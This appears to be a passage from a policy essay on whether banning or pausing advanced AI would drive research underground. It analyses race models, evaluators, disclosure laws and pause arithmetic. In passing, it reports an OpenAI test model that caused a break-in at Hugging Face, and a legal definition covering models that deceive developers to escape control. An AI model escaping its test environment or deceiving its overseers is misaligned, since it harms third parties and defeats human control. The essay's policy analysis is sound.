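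The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows anything about either team's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. One of them now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

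- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. It therefore gains ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. It therefore loses ε/2.

Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(2*e*), or at *s* = 1 if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose from lowering its safety level, and the risk rises to 80%.

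Armstrong and colleagues then model teams that each know only their own capability, and finally teams that know every team's capability. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams.

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes few precautions if it is weak, because it can hardly win otherwise, and more if it is strong. When both teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. At full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, because if it took more precautions, the other team could cut its own and overtake it.

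The model is often a reason to worry about openness, since the risk is lowest in the column where nobody knows anything. But secrecy between rivals cannot produce that much ignorance, because teams would also have to be ignorant of their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were close to that position in 2013, when nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. By 2026 the leading companies knew a great deal about their own models. A disclosure law would move them from the fourth column to the fifth, which leaves the risk unchanged in the first row, lowers it in the second and raises it in the third.

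The model also covers only what rivals know. It leaves out regulators, outside testers and any way for one team to learn from another's accidents, which are the main things a hidden project loses. A company could show its AI systems to inspectors and still keep its progress from competitors, so even if the model is right, it is not a reason to hide work from inspectors.

### Races with luck and spies

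In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. They gave each side a chance of winning of

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*m*d</sup>),

where *d* is its lead over the other side, and e here is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50.

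Emery-Xu and colleagues found that two countries compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but both cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races, so in most others it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. In their plotted example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is more dangerous only when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6.

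This substantially weakens the case for secrecy, though it is hard to say how much finishing first matters in the AI race. A company that finishes a model a month early does not usually win the market for good. But if the first AI able to improve itself gave its owner a permanent advantage, a month's lead could decide who gets that advantage, and many people in the industry seem to think this might happen.

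Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each side then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer. In the two-team case, their formula raises the risk from 50% to 75% if both sides' safety counts equally and the higher score always wins. This version seems more realistic for AI, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

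Historical examples of how secrecy affects races are mixed. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles while keeping the real number secret. The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959, and the United States rapidly built up its own arsenal. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so secrecy about Soviet weakness had made the race worse. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a similar programme. Openness intensified the space race, as the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 pushed the United States to speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and each has other plausible explanations, so they do not test it.

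The missile case is still a useful warning about bans, because a government that suspects a rival of running a secret AI project, and can't check, may race against one that is small or doesn't exist. After the Second World War, Albert Einstein said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people react to what they see a rival do. The experiment paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but increased the chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

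Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han expected. The players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The clearest pattern appeared only in a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, where the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice, other things equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

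Every player could see what the other had done, so the experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have helped. Secrecy would have hidden both the careless choices that players copied and the careful ones that encouraged them to play safe. The players also risked modest payoffs of their own, and their failures harmed nobody else.

### Embedded evaluators

Rival companies could agree to slow down, but each would have to trust the others not to race ahead in secret. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a company and follow its unreleased models. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment.

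In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled the problem these evaluators are meant to solve. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. "Pacing" means that both firms advance only as fast as safety research.

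Firms that can see each other's progress may keep to an agreed pace because each knows that the other would start racing if it cheated. If they can see only released models, a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other finds out, and the longer that takes, the more it gains from cheating.

Some invented numbers show how much the delay can matter. Suppose that a year at full speed multiplies a firm's own profits by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 39%, that safety research moves at half of full speed, and that firms value profits a year away at 55% of profits today. Suppose also that the yearly chance of disaster is the same however far AI is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these results:

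| Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Longest delay at which firms would still keep pace |
|---|---|
| 18% | None; they race even if they can see everything |
| 26% | About 7 months |
| 33% | About 27 months |
| 39% or more | Any delay |

An evaluator who reported progress immediately would make a difference only in the middle two rows. In the first row, the firms think racing is worth the risk, and in the last, they are frightened enough to hold back even without one. Even in the middle rows, evaluators would only make restraint possible. In the hidden-progress version of the model, it is also always an equilibrium for both firms to race, meaning that neither could do better by slowing down alone. The firms would still have to agree on a pace, and the model assumes they agree about the danger, which real companies often don't.

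The model also leaves out one of the best reasons for embedded evaluators, which is that an AI system can cause harm before its owner deploys it. The model assumes there is no risk until deployment, but the system behind the Hugging Face break-in caused harm from inside the company. An evaluator already working there in May might have noticed the warning signs, or might have missed them like everyone else, but would have been there in late July without needing an invitation.

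Evaluators would be more useful if a company could not dismiss them after an unwelcome report or choose which months they examine. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, so a legal right of access would be stronger. These protections would not expose covert work, because people who hide a project from the government will not invite an evaluator in.

### Disclosure laws and protection for staff

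California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which is important because much of the best work stays undisclosed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

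Neither deadline would probably have changed what outsiders learned in July. OpenAI announced its responsibility for the break-in within a day of discovering it, faster than either law requires. An earlier report would have had to be about the outage of 4 July. If that outage counted as an incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably argue that an overloaded server did not qualify.

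Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to report near misses, such as a model getting out of its test environment. Companies would then have to report many trivial events, and they might fear lawsuits or punishment. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, could reduce that fear. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot fine them and shares the lessons without their names. California keeps incident reports confidential too, but its public summaries are due only once a year, which is slow for a field where a new model can appear every few weeks.

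Staff may notice a problem before their employer admits it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and bars contracts that would silence them, which addresses part of the problem that OpenAI's exit agreements revealed. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it might not cover an engineer who repaired a server and wondered why AI agents had overloaded it. Extending the protection to everyone at the company, including contractors, would add little burden.

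### Safety research under a ban

A ban on advanced AI could drive safety researchers into hiding along with other AI researchers, unless it allowed safety research to continue. A government could license safety researchers to test and modify existing models on registered chips, and require them to report their findings to the regulator. Licensed researchers would keep access to colleagues, critics and incident reports.

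It is hard to decide what counts as safety research. Researchers started training models on people's ratings of the models' answers partly to make AI follow human wishes, but the technique also helped turn language models into commercial products. Under a broad exemption for safety research, a company could describe almost any improvement as safety work. A narrower exemption might allow tests and small modifications but forbid new large training runs and changes that raise a model's scores on dangerous abilities.

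A narrow exemption would prevent researchers from studying problems that appear only in more capable models. Those problems arguably don't need solving unless a covert project is building such a model despite the ban. In that case, the regulator might want a few closely supervised laboratories to study what the model could do. This would be the hardest exemption to defend to the public, since it would permit some of the work the ban was meant to stop.

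## Whether restriction raises or lowers the total risk

A ban could make each remaining AI project more dangerous and still reduce the total danger, if few enough projects carried on. The 2016 panel did not weigh the added danger per project against the drop in the number of projects. Researchers and campaigners have argued about this since 2023, when the open letter that Villasenor criticised asked laboratories to pause.

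It isn't clear that anyone has polled experts on this exact question. Surveys like Pew's measure how worried AI experts are, but a very worried expert might want a ban or fear that one would backfire. The arguments therefore come from people who chose to write about the subject, most of whom campaign on it or work in AI.

### Why a ban might backfire

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe by weakening alignment research, making a sudden jump in AI capability more likely, and pushing research "underground, and to countries with looser regulations".

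Belrose expected illegal laboratories to appear in the countries that paused and use chips abroad over the internet. Researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely. Some of this is plausible, although an American ban could also cover American cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI chips.

Belrose's best point is that a ban removes the careful people first. Suppose 20 of 100 laboratories are careless, and a ban stops all 80 careful ones and 15 of the careless ones. Every laboratory left is careless, but there are now 5 careless laboratories instead of 20, so the public may well be safer. Belrose describes how the mix of researchers would get worse, but she doesn't estimate how many would be left.

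She also assumed that only some countries would pause, because each could gain by refusing to sign an agreement or by signing and cheating. Even a worldwide pause would be harmful, in her view, because a global authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. This objection applies even if nobody evades the ban.

Her claim about alignment research has held up less well. Belrose pointed out that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and produced mostly theory, much of it misleading in her opinion. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models like GPT-4, but a pause in late 2026 would leave them with far more capable models and several years of unanswered questions about how those models behave. The Hugging Face break-in supports her view that researchers learn from capable models, but it also suggests that alignment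 was going worse than she thought.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is more concerned about China. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), he argues that China would not stop just because the United States did, so the bill would give China an advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

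Castro does not warn there that research would go underground. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, an account of another Castro article, claims that a ban "would drive research underground", but it doesn't attribute those words to him. In its own summary of that article, ITIF warns of lost scientific progress and weaker national security, and recommends audits and incident monitoring instead of a ban.

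"Nothing" is too strong. China has less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so if American companies stopped and China carried on as before, there would be much less frontier research. China would probably expand, though, and other countries would want the chips that American companies could no longer use for training. Castro's worry about who would end up ahead is harder to dismiss.

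Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* adds North Korea, Iran, terrorists and drug cartels to the list of those who would continue AI research after a Western ban. These groups have very different resources. A cartel might misuse a leaked model, but it could do so without a ban, and it could not realistically train a better one.

### Why hidden work might be small and slow

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want work on superintelligence stopped everywhere, including in governments' own laboratories. The online supplement *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, which accompanies their book, responds to the fear of tyranny by arguing that a ban need not be very invasive while a cutting-edge model requires huge numbers of specialised chips. It adds that a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development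 in ten years, but only if people keep improving chips and algorithms.

This is persuasive for large training runs but less so for research on algorithms, much of which needs few chips, as MIRI's own Peter Barnett found. Most people would hardly notice a ban on frontier training, but AI researchers would notice some of the monitoring that Scher proposes.

Some people who want a halt would be glad to see AI research go underground. Researchers now build on one another's results, but hidden groups could not share their discoveries with one another. They would also have trouble raising money from investors or selling AI services. On this view, many small, isolated groups would be much less dangerous than the present research community.

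A simple calculation shows how much isolation could slow research. Suppose progress requires ten discoveries in a fixed order, and each of 100 groups has a 10% chance of making the next one in any year. If the groups share their results, at least one will almost certainly succeed each year, so all of them will have all ten discoveries after ten years. If they work in isolation, a typical group will have made one discovery by then, and the luckiest will probably have made about four.

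The argument works well for small groups but not for governments. A state programme could put thousands of researchers in contact with one another and pay them without selling anything. The Manhattan Project was secret, but its scientists were not isolated from each other. Hidden groups would also start with everything published before the ban, and AI systems able to do research could replace some of their lost colleagues.

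Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1–10% of its former level under an international agreement that made the research illegal. He reasons that most people and companies obey the law and that investors would leave a field where the work could lead to prison. He calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

Scher's reasons apply mainly to companies and academics. The threat of prison does not deter a government, which controls law enforcement, and a secret programme could hire researchers who had lost their jobs. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem for an agreement. His estimate also assumes an international ban, so it doesn't apply if only the United States stops.

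Krueger and his coauthors propose a "hardwired" pause, which would deal with secret programmes by changing the chips. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. A government or criminal who stole or smuggled the new chips could not use them to build a better model. Anyone who wanted to continue in secret would have to hide old chips or build a secret factory, and Krueger thinks the second would be extremely difficult.

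He reports that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. That would leave up to 20,000 H100 equivalents, which would need about two years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. If governments found only 98.5%, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the missing chips could complete the same run in seven weeks. A difference of less than two percentage points could therefore determine whether a secret frontier project was practical, provided that one group held most of the missing chips.

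Manufacturers would also have to prevent anyone from adapting the new chips for training. According to Scher, the closest precedent for limiting which models a chip can run is the digital locks on media and software, which have a poor record. Building the restriction into the hardware might work better. Even then, the plan would do little to prevent small experiments on old chips, or research by any government-approved model that was good at it.

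### How quickly a hidden project could catch up

A small hidden project could become a large problem if it kept improving while everyone else paused. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, takes this possibility seriously in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) but still supports efforts to make restraint possible. He accepts that advanced AI could kill everyone.

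He starts from an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A hidden group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need methods ten times as efficient to match a leader that had stopped. That would take about 3.3 halvings (log₂10), or a little over two years. A group with a hundredth of the computing power would need twice as long.

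Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on them and they would have fewer chips. The table extends his calculation to slower rates of progress.

| Hidden group's computing power | Progress at the recent pace | At half that pace | At a tenth of that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leader's | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 22 years |
| 1% of the leader's | 4.4 years | 8.9 years | 44 years |

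The last column would apply if Scher's upper estimate were right and progress fell in proportion to effort. Progress would probably fall by less, because a smaller field would drop its least promising ideas first. The eight-month figure has a range of 5 to 14 months, so at the recent pace a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power might take between a year and a half and almost four years to catch up. AI systems that do research could shorten that time further.

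A hidden group would pose the greater danger once it moved past a paused leader, with nobody outside able to check its work. Catching up would not be a disaster in itself, since the leader's own models would already exist. While the group was catching up, governments could also locate more chips or lower the limit on how many chips people may use without inspection.

Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades. He is more hopeful about a ban within one country, because people mostly obey a government that is serious about enforcing it. The United States would find it much harder to be sure that China had no secret programme to improve algorithms. He thinks the surveillance needed for such certainty would be frightening in its own right.

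This position is more useful than either extreme because it gives the pause a time limit and makes the result depend on quantities researchers can try to measure, such as the number of missing chips and the speed of algorithmic progress.

### A break-even test

Arithmetic can show how dangerous hidden work would have to be for a ban to raise the total risk. Let *q* be the share of former research effort that continues in hiding, and let *k* be how many times as dangerous each unit of that effort becomes. If risk is proportional to effort, a ban multiplies the yearly risk by *q* × *k*, so it raises the risk only if *k* is greater than 1/*q*.

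| Who continues | Share of former effort (*q*) | Break-even danger per unit (*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher's lower estimate | 1% | 100 |
| Scher's upper estimate | 10% | 10 |
| An invented case with a large state programme | 40% | 2.5 |

These figures are illustrative. At *k* = 10, a hidden team of 100 people would be as dangerous as 1,000 people working openly. That seems high for a team that had lost its outside testers but still wanted to control what it built. A *k* of 2.5 is much easier to believe. The test therefore favours a ban that leaves only scattered groups, but gives no clear answer if a big government programme survives.

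Nobody has measured *k*, and the answer depends on how dangerous people think open development is. If an open project has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, a hidden project of the same size can be at most twice as dangerous. If the open project's chance is 1%, the hidden one could be up to 100 times as dangerous. This may help explain why the two sides often don't address each other's arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would probably kill everyone no matter who built it, so secrecy could add little to the risk. Someone like Belrose, who is more optimistic about alignment in open laboratories, has more reason to worry about moving the work elsewhere.

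If groups have different values of *k*, their shares of the risk add up. For example, if small groups kept 5% of the effort at four times the danger, and a state kept 40% at one and a half times, the total would be 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the ban would cut the yearly risk by a fifth.

A ban can also create new risks in work that stays legal. Belrose predicted that companies would exploit the definition of a frontier model by training smaller models that used their parameters more efficiently. If this work carried a quarter of the risk that existed before the ban, the total in the example would rise to 1.05, and the ban would do slightly more harm than good.

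The assumption that risk is proportional to effort is doubtful too. If forty groups each have 1% of the former effort, they add up to 40%, but perhaps none of them could ever train a dangerous model, while one government with the same 40% might. So the size of the largest hidden project probably matters more than the total effort.

### How long a pause should last

A lower yearly risk can add up to a higher total if it lasts longer. If open development carried a 3% risk each year for five years, after which AI was safe, the total risk would be about 14%. A ban that cut the yearly risk to 1% but lasted twenty years would bring the total to about 18%. With these figures, the ban would have to end within fifteen years to be worthwhile, unless people used the time to make AI safer.

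*q* × *k* leaves out the main reason for a pause, which is to make AI safer. Carlsmith compares how much another year of safety research would reduce the danger with how much people would lose by waiting. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, a pause is worth continuing for civilisation as a whole as long as each year reduces the danger from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He thinks safety researchers could easily manage this for several years.

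People alive today would also lose by waiting, because safe superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, that counts only the interests of people now living. Bostrom finds that a pause should last a few years at most. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, which gives a yearly risk of death of 2.5%. Carlsmith prefers 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Carlsmith's figure seems better for a short pause, since it counts the deaths that would happen during it.

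A hypothetical example shows how much these figures matter. In it, superintelligence built today has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each year of safety research reduces the remaining risk by a tenth. The table gives the length of pause with the best chance of reaching safe superintelligence.

| Yearly risk while waiting | Best length of pause |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, from existential threats other than AI | 29 years |
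| 0.1% from those threats and 1% from hidden AI projects | 7 years |
| 0.75%, Carlsmith's figure for a living person's risk of death | 10 years |
| 2.5%, Bostrom's figure for the same | No pause |

If hidden work carried even a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the best length for a pause would fall from 29 years to 7. That pause would lower the total chance of catastrophe only modestly, from 20% to about 16%. If hidden projects became more dangerous as they caught up, the best pause would be even shorter.

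The last two rows leave out future generations, to whom Carlsmith gives a lot of weight. In all four rows, the benefits of AI arrive only with superintelligence. A ban that permitted narrower systems for medicine would delay fewer of the benefits that Castro expects, though Carlsmith suspects that such systems would be a weaker substitute for superintelligence than their supporters hope.

### What happens when a pause ends

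The end of a pause could be dangerous even if nobody had cheated, because chips would have kept improving and companies might rush to use them all at once. Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times after twenty. People in the field call this build-up of unused computing power an overhang. A sudden jump in capability would give researchers less chance to find faults in a moderately capable system before a much more capable one arrived.

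The effect is small for a short pause. At Belrose's rate, a dollar would buy about 15% more computing power after six months and 74% more after two years. But companies might also keep buying chips during the pause. If the world's AI computing power kept growing at its recent rate, there would be about eleven times as much after two years. Krueger's plan would largely prevent this buildup by stopping the production of training chips, but a ban on training alone would not.

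Governments could also lift a pause in stages. Carlsmith would prefer a system that required developers to show that each new level of AI was safe before moving to the next, with the standards changing as hidden projects caught up. This might work well within one country, where a regulator could keep a company's secrets from its competitors. But an international regulator would probably employ people from rival countries. Anything they learned about an approved American model could reach a hidden Chinese project, or the reverse, so the approval process might shorten the pause.

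People also disagree about when a pause should start. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of the 2023 debate, describes a "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers would have the best models to study. The pause should be slightly shorter than the leader's head start over its rivals. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for almost two years and still stay ahead.

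A surgical pause is difficult because people may not recognise the right moment to begin it. It also depends on knowing how far ahead the leader is. Hidden work makes that harder to judge, and a hidden rival could be closer than it looks. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, prefers to stop as soon as possible, and thinks a pause would be harder to achieve once AI had reached human level.

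### Who ends up ahead

A ban could lower the risk of extinction but still put worse people in power. Carlsmith worries that democracies might give up their lead to authoritarian governments, and he criticises AI safety advocates for being too reluctant to admit this risk. He also worries that enforcing an international ban could concentrate too much power in one country or one shared AI project. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book plays this down by comparing a ban to existing treaties on nuclear weapons. Those treaties did not produce a tyranny, but they did not cover research that someone could do with eight chips.

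A rival is less certain to carry on than Castro suggests. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. He is right if governments believe in the danger, but a government that doesn't may see only the benefits of building it.

Carlsmith uses an example to show how a country's choice about whether to rush AI development could depend on what it expects its rival to do. If both countries rush and yours finishes first, there is a 50% chance of extinction. If the rival finishes first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. When the rival is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too. But when the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and most governments that believed these numbers would hold back as well.

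A country might still fear that its rival was continuing in secret. The worse it thinks the rival's victory would be, the less of that risk it would accept. We can give extinction a value of 0, the country's own victory a value of 1, and the outcome where both hold back a value halfway between those of the two countries' victories. We also assume that the country would win if it rushed, and that a rival who cheated would win if the country held back.

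| Value of the rival's victory | Highest chance of cheating at which you would still hold back |
|---|---|
| 1, as good as your own | 80% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0, as bad as extinction | None; you would rush even if you trusted the rival |

In the middle row, inspections would only have to convince each government that its rival had less than a 37% chance of getting away with a secret project. In the bottom row, no inspection could help, because the country would rather risk extinction than share the outcome. Castro's claim that China will not stop assumes that its leaders are near that row or don't believe in the danger at all.
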